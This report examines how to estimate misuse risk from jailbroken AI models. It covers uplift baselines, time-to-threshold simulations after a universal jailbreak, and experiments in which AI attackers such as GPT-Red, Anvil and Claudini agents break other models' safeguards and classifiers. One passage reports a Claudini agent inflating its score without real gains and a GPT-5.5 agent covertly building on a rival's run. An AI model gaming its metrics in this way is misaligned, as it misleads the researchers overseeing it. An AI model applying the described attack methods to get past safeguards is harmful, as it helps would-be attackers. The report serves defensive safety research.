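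The last two rows can describe the same attackers. A developer who measures uplift against the tools of 2023 would report $720 million, because that baseline leaves out the help that newer models give. One who measures against present-day tools would report $120 million. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring harmful uplift against "conventional tools", but an open-weight model that anyone can download may by now be one of them. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

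*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight releases with existing tools and proprietary models, but reports that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. Small increases in risk can still add up, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth in overall risk. For example, if each of eight releases raised attackers' chance of success by 10% relative to the one before, that chance would more than double.

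The baseline can also affect how strong a company makes its safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that relaxing them didn't meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

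Williams and colleagues point out that misuse risk would stay the same only if attackers already know about the competitor's riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the last condition unlikely. It fails when an attacker uses a weaker model without safeguards to get past a stronger model's safeguards, because the attacker can then combine the first model's compliance with the second's greater capability.

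Publishing both figures would help, but developers also have to define absolute risk carefully. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged its contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", both relative to other developers and in absolute terms. It defined absolute risk as the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. That definition leaves out what an attacker can do with a less careful company's model, including using it against Anthropic's safeguards. The rating also predates the disclosure about unfiltered contractor chats that The Next Web reported. Anthropic's August report again covers both kinds of risk, which thezvi welcomes.

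### How long a developer has after a jailbreak

The annual estimate assumes that safeguards keep working about as well as they did in testing. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate what happens if the safeguards suddenly stop working. In the simulation, attempts begin at random times, and on a chosen day somebody releases a universal jailbreak. From then on, the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster, unguarded pace. The simulation counts how many attempts succeed each day.

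The number of successful attacks rises over weeks because attackers still have most of the project to do after even a perfect jailbreak. In the invented example, an attacker working without AI help has 20 of the 60 answers by day 40. The remaining 40 would have taken another 80 days, but with the jailbreak they take 20. Someone who starts on the day of the jailbreak needs 30 days to get all 60.

In the published simulation, risk crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has a one-month deadline for corrections, which leaves two months to spare. The three-month figure comes from example inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary.

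The developer has that spare time because the attacker's project is slow. If AI help made the whole project three times as fast, the three months would shrink to about one, and the developer would have no spare time. If the project were ten times as fast, the risk would reach the threshold in about nine days. Both times would probably be even shorter, because more people would finish before giving up and the risk would climb towards a higher level. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) observes that attackers who adopt AI can work faster and with fewer resources. That report concerns cyberattacks, where the response-time argument is weakest. The argument is stronger for biological weapons, because Anthropic expects these projects to involve biological processes that take months, and AI advice can shorten planning more easily than it can shorten those processes.

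The developer also has to learn that a jailbreak exists. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, and criminals have no reason to report them. An AI-equipped attacker who finds a private jailbreak could therefore be well into a project before the developer's month begins.

In the February report, Anthropic says that jailbreaks found through its bounty programme and by outside red-teamers took longer to fix than it had hoped. It was not aware of any public universal jailbreak since it introduced its stronger classifiers in May 2025. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that no private ones exist.

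The simulation also includes only one jailbreak. If a new one appeared every 50 days and took 10 days to fix, the safeguards would be down one day in five. If automated search produced one every 15 days and each still took 10 days to fix, the safeguards would be down two days in three. A developer could then meet its one-month deadline every time and still leave the model exposed for most of the year.

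Clymer and colleagues expect the developer to restrict access to the model as a last resort. This happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after a reported jailbreak. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes it as the first use of such government authorities to restrict an AI model. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was. A developer can cut off access quickly, but it may have to do so before people agree on how serious the danger is, and it can't take back answers that attackers have already saved.

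### Assumptions that AI help strains

The uplift model makes six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, for example by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. Each assumption is harder to justify when the attacker is well equipped.

1. *Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks.* If an AI agent cuts a project to ten days, the attempt drops out of the count entirely.
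2. *A fixed number of attempts takes place each year, spread evenly.* More people may try once the work is easier, and they may all start soon after a jailbreak becomes public.
3. *Attempts are independent.* Attackers who depend on the same model or jailbreak will tend to succeed or fail together. The average damage per year could stay the same, but a year with several successes becomes more likely.
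4. *The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.* A model might also let an attacker do more damage. Nor does evasion have to cost the attacker much time: The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about FAR.AI's automated tests, gives the cost of finding a jailbreak in API credits, which are simply money.
5. *Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would of an unguarded model.* Suppose a second model can supply 45 of the 60 answers in the example. Only 15 requests then have to get past the safeguards, at a day and a half each, and the project takes 52.5 days. The attacker finishes before day 60 without being any better at jailbreaking.
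6. *Novices make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more.* A person can act on only a few answers a day. An agent working on a computer can act on far more, so *Q* could rise sharply, at least for cyberattacks.

The fixed number of attempts and the focus on time look especially doubtful for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models in which AI can change four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these effects for one ransomware scenario, and language models simulating experts estimated them for the others. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time raised the estimated total risk, with all four factors contributing and none dominating.

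Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in total risk. If AI raised each factor by half, total risk would be about five times as high. The same happens within a single attack, which Murray and colleagues divide into steps that must all succeed. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of five steps succeeds about 3% of the time, and raising the chance at each step to 60% raises the overall chance to nearly 8%.

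The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. In the model by Clymer and colleagues, the corresponding quantities, *a* and *D*, stay fixed whatever AI the attacker has. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI, so their estimates leave out the effort of evading safeguards. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

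Clymer and colleagues also caution that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally more useful than having no model. They advise particular care where a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. AISI adds that developers will probably need to revise such a safety case as the non-AI parts of an attack become easier.

Choosing a pessimistic value for every input could make an estimate too conservative. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. In the invented example, assuming that AI help cut attackers' evasion time tenfold multiplied the defended model's contribution by seven. A developer who assumes such attackers when none exist could hold back a useful model, and one who overlooks real ones could underestimate the risk sevenfold. Only experiments can show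 whether an attacker's AI comes close to the assumed tenfold cut.

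## Experiments in which one model attacks another

Several research groups have had AI models attack other models and measured how often the attacks succeed. None timed an attacker with and without AI help, so the results can't serve as direct inputs to the uplift model. But they give some idea of how much an attacker gains from a stronger model.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target (*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, first posted May 2025). They varied the capability of both sides, so their results bear directly on matched attackers.

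### More than 600 attacker-target pairs

Panfilov and colleagues used 22 models as attackers, all open-weight. They first removed the models' refusal training, because a capable model that refuses to write attacks would look like a weak attacker. The 29 targets included the original versions of these models and closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The attackers used up to four published methods. In each, the attacker writes messages in ordinary language and sees only the target's replies, much as a human red-teamer would. With each method, an attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. A separate grading model checked every answer. A request counted as broken if any try succeeded, and the pair's attack success rate is the share of requests that the best method broke. A rate of 30% means that the attacker got harmful answers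 to 15 of the 50 requests, possibly after dozens of tries at each.

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. The attackers scored between 15% and 62%, and removing their refusal training changed these scores by at most four percentage points.

An attacking model's average success across all targets rose almost linearly with its score on an exam that doesn't test jailbreaking. Scores on the social-science questions predicted success better than scores on the science and engineering questions. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers draw on persuasion and psychological insight, though they note that a correlation can't establish this. If they are right, a developer who checks a new model only for dangerous scientific knowledge could miss how good it is at attacking other models.

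The study also varied the model that scores the attacker's progress during an attack. A better scoring model identified the most promising message more reliably, but it made almost no difference to whether any of the 25 tries succeeded. An attacker willing to make that many tries can therefore manage without a second strong model to score them.

### The capability gap

For any one target, success depends on how far the attacker's score lies above or below the target's. Panfilov and colleagues don't simply subtract one percentage from the other. They first convert each score *p* to its log-odds:

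logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that an improvement from 89% to 99% counts more than four times as much as one from 20% to 30%. The capability gap is the difference between the converted scores:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They then fit a straight line for each target:

logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

The median line for the log-odds of success against the capability gap has a slope (k) of 1.73 and an intercept (b) of −0.79, leaving out four targets that fit poorly. Each extra unit of gap therefore multiplies the attacker's odds of success by about 5.6. The success rate follows an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for attackers far weaker than the target to close to 100% for far stronger ones.

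The table applies the median line to a target that scores 80% on the exam.

| Attacker's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.39 | 4% |
| 62% (the best attacker in the experiment) | −0.90 | 9% |
| 80% (a matched attacker) | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% |

For this target, a developer who assumes a matched attacker should expect more than three times as many broken requests as one who assumes the best attacker in the experiment.

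Panfilov and colleagues describe a sharp drop in attack success once the target is more capable than the attacker. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against each target fell slowly as the target's score approached 62%, the best attacker's score, and quickly above it. The median success rate falls less sharply. An attacker as capable as its target already fails on most requests, and a slightly weaker one still gets some answers. A developer therefore can't treat its model as safe just because it is a little more capable than any model attackers have.

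If attackers and targets improve at the same pace, the capability gap between them stays at zero and the predicted attack success rate stays at 31%. Making a model more capable therefore doesn't lower the success rate of equally capable attackers. To do that, a developer has to reduce the success rate at a given gap through better safety training or other safeguards.

Four early Llama models from Meta were exceptions to the general trend. They resisted attack much better than their exam scores predicted, even when the attacker was far stronger. Three belonged to the Llama 2 generation, which also tends to refuse harmless requests, and the fourth had apparently been trained to resist this kind of attack. Later Llama models returned to the trend, so the extra protection may have made the models less useful than Meta was willing to accept.

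Two checks support the curve. When Panfilov and colleagues fitted it only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family, it still closely matched the results for closed reasoning models. They also repeated one of the methods on 50 requests from ClearHarm, a test set about catastrophic harms. Every attacker did better than on HarmBench, but success rose with the gap in much the same way. The choice of requests therefore affects the level of the curve, but its shape seems fairly stable.

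The experiment's main weakness for this question is that every closed frontier target outscored every attacker. The only evenly matched pairs were open-weight models, which were well behind the frontier even then. Applying the 31% figure to a frontier model attacked by its equal means assuming that the capability gap between attacker and target matters in the same way at much higher levels of capability.

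### Human testers against stronger models

People improve slowly compared with AI models, so Panfilov and colleagues use the median line to forecast how often a human red-teamer of fixed ability would succeed as targets get better. They assume that the human would score 89.8% on the exam. The predicted success rate is then 49% against a target that scores 85%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 2% against one that scores 98%.

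If the forecast is right, a developer whose safety case relies on a human red team could see the team find fewer jailbreaks each year without knowing whether the safeguards had improved or the team had fallen behind the model. If the team had fallen behind, a criminal with a strong AI model could still get through. The 3,000 hours of human red-teaming behind Anthropic's 2025 safeguards would then become less informative with every new model, even if someone repeated them in full.

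The evidence for the forecast is thin, though. Panfilov and colleagues tested no human attackers and instead assumed that a person would score 89.8% on a multiple-choice exam. Near the top of the scale, a few ambiguous questions could shift a model's score enough to change the prediction a lot. People also learn during a test and apply a trick that worked on one request to the next, which the automated methods didn't do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public prompt-injection contest in which successes against several models came faster after the first 4,000 attempts, possibly because contestants were reusing attacks that had worked.

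Skilled human attackers also still succeeded in 2026. UK AISI's team did so against GPT-5.6, though it had inside information about the safeguards. An expert working alone may well be falling behind, as the forecast implies, but a red team's ability is no longer fixed if it uses AI models too.

### Does the curve hold for 2026 models?

There is no known rerun of the curve on 2026 models, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which used small open-weight models to attack three of Anthropic's models. The attackers had no refusal training and received only the text that the targets returned. For each of 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from insults to malware, Franco ran two kinds of attack against every target. One adapted to the target's answers, and the other made a single attempt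 without feedback.

The combined success rate was 5.8% against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.2% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The curve predicts low rates when the attacker is much weaker than the target. If Fable 5.1 is more capable than Fable 5, the curve also predicts a lower rate against it, but the rate was higher.

Franco used a newer attacker against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the change. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attackers do better, but a stronger attacker should do better on every measure. Instead, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the single-attempt success rate rose about 18-fold, the adaptive rate rose less than twofold, and adaptive attacks on child safety succeeded only about half as often. Franco therefore trusts the direction of the change more than its size. Franco hasn't run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would show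 how much of the change came from the attacker.

The results also varied by subject. On cybersecurity requests, the attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. A single capability gap can't explain why a target resists attacks better on one subject than on another, and a safety case about cyberattacks needs the success rate on cybersecurity requests.

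Evidence from other groups also suggests that capability only partly explains how well a model resists attack. In the prompt-injection contest, attack success correlated only weakly with the target's score on a test of graduate-level science (a correlation of −0.31, with a p-value of 0.3). A model's family and training seemed to matter more. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, however, contestants succeeded less often against larger models, in 0.5% of chats with Opus, 1.0% with Sonnet and 1.3% with Haiku. The correlation's p-value implies that it covered only about a dozen models, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of capability.

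*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested one automated attack on ten models, with 100 harmful requests each, and found that a model's size did not predict its robustness. The attack succeeded on at least 97% of requests against both a 12-billion-parameter model and a trillion-parameter one. However, size is only a rough proxy for capability, and success rates this high show little about how targets differ. The number of queries is more informative: the resistant models took 13,000 to 24,000 per 100 requests. That would matter to an attacker who pays for each query or risks a ban with each, though perhaps not to one with an unlimited budget.

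An automated attacker that does well against ordinary models may fail badly against frontier ones. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent revised its own attacks over 150 rounds against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Its starting configuration, developed on easier targets, had no success in the first four rounds. By round 36, the agent estimated its true success rate at about 1–2%. It later found some attacks that worked, so the early failure showed only that the attacks needed more work.

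None of these tests pits a frontier attacker without safeguards against a frontier target. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) uses strong attackers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but its targets are coding agents that run on open-weight models. The attackers therefore have the advantage, the reverse of what Franco tested. Attacks between equally matched frontier models matter most for developers' safety cases but remain the least studied.

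Exam scores also don't account for training a model to attack. Panfilov and colleagues warn that their curve may fail if someone turns a weak model into a strong attacker by training it specifically to jailbreak others. At the time, such attackers often did poorly against newer targets. That has since changed, at least inside OpenAI. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's purpose-built attacker outperforms the general-purpose GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries.

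### Agents that improve on published attacks

An attacker model can also develop new attack methods. In *Claudini* (first posted in March 2026 and since updated), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attacks, the results of those attacks, a computing cluster and a way of scoring new attacks. The agents tested one idea after another, largely on their own, with white-box access to the models on which they developed their attacks.

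One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI designed to classify messages as safe or unsafe. In two separate runs, agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 produced attacks on this model. The attacks were tested on 40 requests that the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They got past the model 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best published attack.

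The other was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had hardened against prompt injection. The best agent-made attacks succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best existing method reached 82% even after it was automatically tuned. The agents had developed these attacks on unrelated models, without seeing the hardened one. To succeed, an attack only had to make the model print a particular word instead of following the user's harmless instruction.

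Results like these depend a good deal on the test conditions. In the first version of their paper, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues reported a 40% success rate for the agents' attacks on the safeguard model and at most 10% for published attacks. In the updated version, the agents' rate doubled, but the rate for published attacks rose nearly fivefold, so the agents' advantage fell from at least fourfold to about 1.7-fold.

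The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. In another test, *Claudini* compared agents that had the whole library of attacks with agents that had only one published attack and an internet connection. Opus 4.6 reached an error score of 0.12 with the library and 2.12 without it, and GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 and 6.03 (lower is better). Even with the library, the agents mostly combined and tuned known ideas and seldom had new ones. This is only weakly reassuring, because the published attacks are available to anyone, and someone only has to organise them into a library once.

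Agents using Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did as well as agents using Opus 4.6 against the hardened model, with both succeeding 100% of the time. On a smaller version of the same target, Kimi K2.6 did slightly better, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 84% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 did worse than both. A developer who assumes that attackers have only open-weight models should still expect them to do about as well at this kind of work as attackers with Opus 4.6.

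The attacks require white-box access, which limits how far the results apply. Outsiders have this access to open-weight models, and to closed models only if they steal the weights. A company that puts an open safeguard model in front of its own product effectively gives attackers a copy to practise on. Attackers can't practise this way on the classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic keep private, and *Claudini* cites this as one reason for considering the potential for serious misuse of its attacks low.

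The agents also needed some supervision. Late in one run, after the agent had stopped making real improvements, it began raising its score in ways that didn't help against new requests. In another, a GPT-5.5 agent found a rival agent's run on the same machines and tried to build on its solutions, so the researchers stopped it and went back to an earlier point. A novice attacker might not spot such problems, but would soon find out whether the attack worked on the real target, which is all an attacker cares about.

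A year earlier, agents were much worse at breaking defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested agents on defences meant to stop slightly altered pictures from fooling image classifiers. The benchmark has 51 defences with the original research code and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent receives the code and succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

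The best agent on the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 21% of them. The best agent on the exercises used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 75% of them, but it broke only 13% of the real defences. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. For example, no agent broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

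In the July 2025 conference version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. Several agents together broke 37% of the defences and 87% of the exercises. No later score seems to be public. Today's agents are far better programmers than Opus 4, so 37% is probably a large underestimate for them. The defences protect image classifiers, which are much simpler than the layered safeguards around a chatbot. The agents also did much worse on real code than on exercises, so success on a tidy laboratory target may not carry over to real systems.

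### Laboratory targets and guarded products

Most of these experiments test only one layer of the safeguards around a commercial model. Panfilov and colleagues mainly test refusal training, with a standard safety instruction added to every target. *Claudini* tests a safeguard model on its own, so an attacker who beat it would still have to get a harmful answer from the model behind it. Franco reached Anthropic's models through a hosted service but did not reproduce the full set of safeguards around a product, and expects those safeguards to reduce real-world success further.

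Account bans could greatly hinder these attacks. Against closed models, Panfilov and colleagues used two methods with up to 25 tries each for each of 50 harmful answers, so one attacker could send as many as 2,500 messages. All the tests on closed models, covering more than 150 pairs of models, cost about $2,000 in fees, or less than $14 a pair. A criminal could easily afford that, but might lose many accounts if the provider was monitoring for attacks. Resold or stolen accounts would help, but none of these experiments includes their price.

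The experiments may also understate attackers' strength, because real attackers can continue past 25 tries, work with a human partner and concentrate on the few requests they need. It is unclear whether more persistence helps. In Franco's test, most successes came in the first one or two rounds of an attack, though the adaptive attack allowed only three rounds. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* allowed far longer searches, some of which eventually succeeded.

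### From a broken request to usable help

AI models grade the answers because there are hundreds of thousands of them, too many for people to read, and the graders disagree. Franco used a panel of five models from different companies and counted a success when at least four judged an answer harmful. One judge confirmed 66.5% of the suspected successes and another 20%. Against Opus 4.8, the success rate was 10.4% if a single vote was enough, 5.8% under the four-vote rule and 1.4% if all five had to agree. Under the single-vote rule, Opus 4.8 also replaced Fable 5.1 as the weakest of the three models. The judges in *AutoRISE* differed even more, with one flagging 0.8% of the frontier models' answers and another 10%.

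How researchers add up successful attacks can matter as much as how they grade them. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) reported that four reasoning models succeeded on 97.14% of 70 harmful requests, but the researchers counted a request as a success if any attacker succeeded against any of nine targets. The rate for a single target ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, so a developer's safety case needs the rate for the developer's own model.

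Getting a model to comply with one harmful request is also much less than finding a universal jailbreak. Someone planning a biological attack who needs dozens of related answers can't be sure of getting them from a method that works on 31% of an assorted list of requests. A cybercriminal may need only one long task completed, so the same success rate can imply very different risks in the two fields.

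In 2025, Anthropic expected that a public jailbreak would make the model somewhat less capable, but that expectation is getting harder to rely on. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and measured how well the models then did on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. The losses were larger on reasoning tasks than on factual recall. The strongest jailbreak against deployed classifiers caused almost no loss. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making frontier models much less capable.

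A developer would still need to convert success rates into evasion time, which takes some guesswork. Suppose the time needed to get a given number of answers is inversely proportional to the success rate. Replacing the best attacker in the Panfilov experiment with a matched one would then cut evasion time by a factor of about 3.5, less than the tenfold cut in the invented pathogen example. That could still be enough for the attacker to succeed. If an attacker with the weaker model needed 90 days to get past the safeguards, one with a matched model would need about 26. With the 30 days of ordinary work added, the second attacker would have all 60 answers on day 56, before giving up on day 60.

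## Developers' tests of their own defences with AI attackers

Developers can use an unguarded frontier model to attack a fully guarded one because they own both, which outside researchers can rarely do. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported how well their own AI attacker did against their own models and compared its results with people's. These tests come closer to a matched attacker than the academic experiments do, though the companies chose both the opponents and the figures to publish.

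### What human testers managed

Anthropic has the longest record of human attempts to break a single kind of safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. They are trained on synthetic examples that follow a written list, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, of what Claude may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. An early form withstood more than 3,000 hours of invited red-teaming, though bounty programme participants found one universal jailbreak.

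In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had red-teamers attack four successive designs, looking for a single method that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's. Success on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and success on all eight counted as a universal jailbreak.

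| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, retested | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | None in the bounty programme |
| January 2026 system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | None |

The January 2026 system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. It is cheap to run. In a month-long trial it flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic did not get this result by blocking requests indiscriminately.

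The ranking is less certain than it appears. If the January system had been no better than the earlier design, testers would have expected to find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement over the two designs in between could easily be due to chance. The single successful attack took 30 hours to find, compared with an average of 33 hours for the two-classifier system.

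Attackers' tools mattered as well as the hours they spent. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier system, but Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether the system passed a safety case would therefore have depended on which of these groups the case assumed as attackers. UK AISI has also reported a fully automated attack that it believes was the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack used only what an ordinary user can see.

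### An attacker that OpenAI trained for the job

OpenAI trained GPT-Red specifically to break other models. The company used as much computing power as in some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage of training that shapes how a finished model behaves. It trained GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models against each other. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for causing failures, and the defenders for resisting while still completing their original tasks. By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI set it against, up to and including GPT-5.5.

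*GPT-Red* compares OpenAI's AI attacker of the same name with human red-teamers on a replica of a public prompt-injection arena. Both attacked GPT-5.1, in scenarios unlike those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts or hours each side had, so we can't calculate from these results how much GPT-Red reduces evasion time. OpenAI published the result in July 2026, when GPT-5.1 already had several successors.

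OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a real system in its office, a vending machine run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulated copy whose actions it could watch. After practising on the copy, it attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The stakes were small, but bans would have done little to stop the attack, because GPT-Red could make its mistakes on the copy.

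To see what the special training added, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, a general model that it had only prompted to attack. In ten scenarios, each attacker tried to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini leak sensitive data. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used less text. Ten scenarios against a small model are weak evidence, but the result fits the warning from Panfilov and colleagues that special training could lift an attacker above their capability-gap curve. A developer who tests against a well-prompted frontier model has therefore not tested against the strongest attacker that someone could build from that model.

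Few outsiders could pay for training on that scale. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and separate from the models it sells, so that criminals can't use its attacking skills. Those skills might make a thief want GPT-Red's weights as much as those of a flagship model.

The defender also became much more robust. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections that GPT-Red had written, and the resulting GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it fails a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI checked whether the model had become safer merely by refusing more or doing less, and found that its normal abilities were unaffected.

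The one-in-2,000 figure comes from testing GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, whose attacks it had already learned from. The test environments were new, but GPT-Red had finished its training before GPT-5.6 existed as a target. A harder test would let GPT-Red train against GPT-5.6 Sol and then repeat the measurement. OpenAI reports that further training of this kind has turned up new threats that break existing models, and that defenders trained on those threats become more robust.

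The figure also doesn't apply to misuse by customers. A model can learn to resist prompt injections, which come from third parties, by ignoring orders that don't come from its user. This doesn't work against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user, whose orders the model is supposed to follow. UK AISI's team found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, often within hours, even though that generation of models resisted GPT-Red well.

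### Claude against Claude's safeguards

Anthropic's attacker, Anvil, deals directly with jailbreaks and relies mainly on Claude's reasoning and skill as an agent. It runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, each adapting to the target's replies, and researchers can supply opening strategies. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the results in detail.

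In February 2026 Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would meet its goal of having an automated system match or outdo its bounty participants by January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as met on 6 October, after a comparison with the bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reported that the system found weaknesses within 48 hours.

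The comparison used the eight questions from the human bounty and three generations of production classifiers, giving 24 combinations. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 of them and an equally severe one in the last. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information. In one bounty campaign, people worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

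Going from seven weeks to two days is roughly a 25-fold cut in calendar time, so the tenfold cut assumed in the pathogen example no longer looks excessive, at least for an attacker with Anvil's advantages. Calendar time overstates the efficiency of a system that runs many sessions at once. But Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average than the human ones after the same number of requests, so parallel sessions can't fully explain its advantage.

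Anvil also looked for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic compared three that Anvil found with the best two that people submitted in the latest bounty. Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case.

Human testers still found kinds of attack that Anvil didn't. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of both sides' attacks into 54 kinds. Both sides had found 30 of these, only the people had found 18, and only Anvil had found six. Anvil scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared kinds, and the kinds that only Anvil found had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only people found. If Anthropic had replaced its human testers with Anvil, it would have missed a third of the kinds of attack in these samples, although mostly weaker ones.

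### Breaking the cyber safeguards

Cyber tests are more demanding for a jailbreak, because the target has to carry out a long piece of work in a simulated environment without setting off the classifiers. Anvil got a guarded Claude Opus 5 to complete the great majority of tasks in four sets of these tests. On the hardest set, which involves past flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anvil sent the target about 2,800 messages per task on average.

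Opus 5's safeguards did slow the AI attacker down. Most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on, and the largest increase was 28-fold. That is a useful delay against someone typing by hand, but an automated attacker can send the extra messages at little expense unless the provider notices thousands of messages about exploiting software and closes the account.

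Outside experts found this much harder. Two teams spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also compared experts with Anvil on 24 combinations of task and model. The experts tried 22 of these and reported success in 11. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to first succeed on each.

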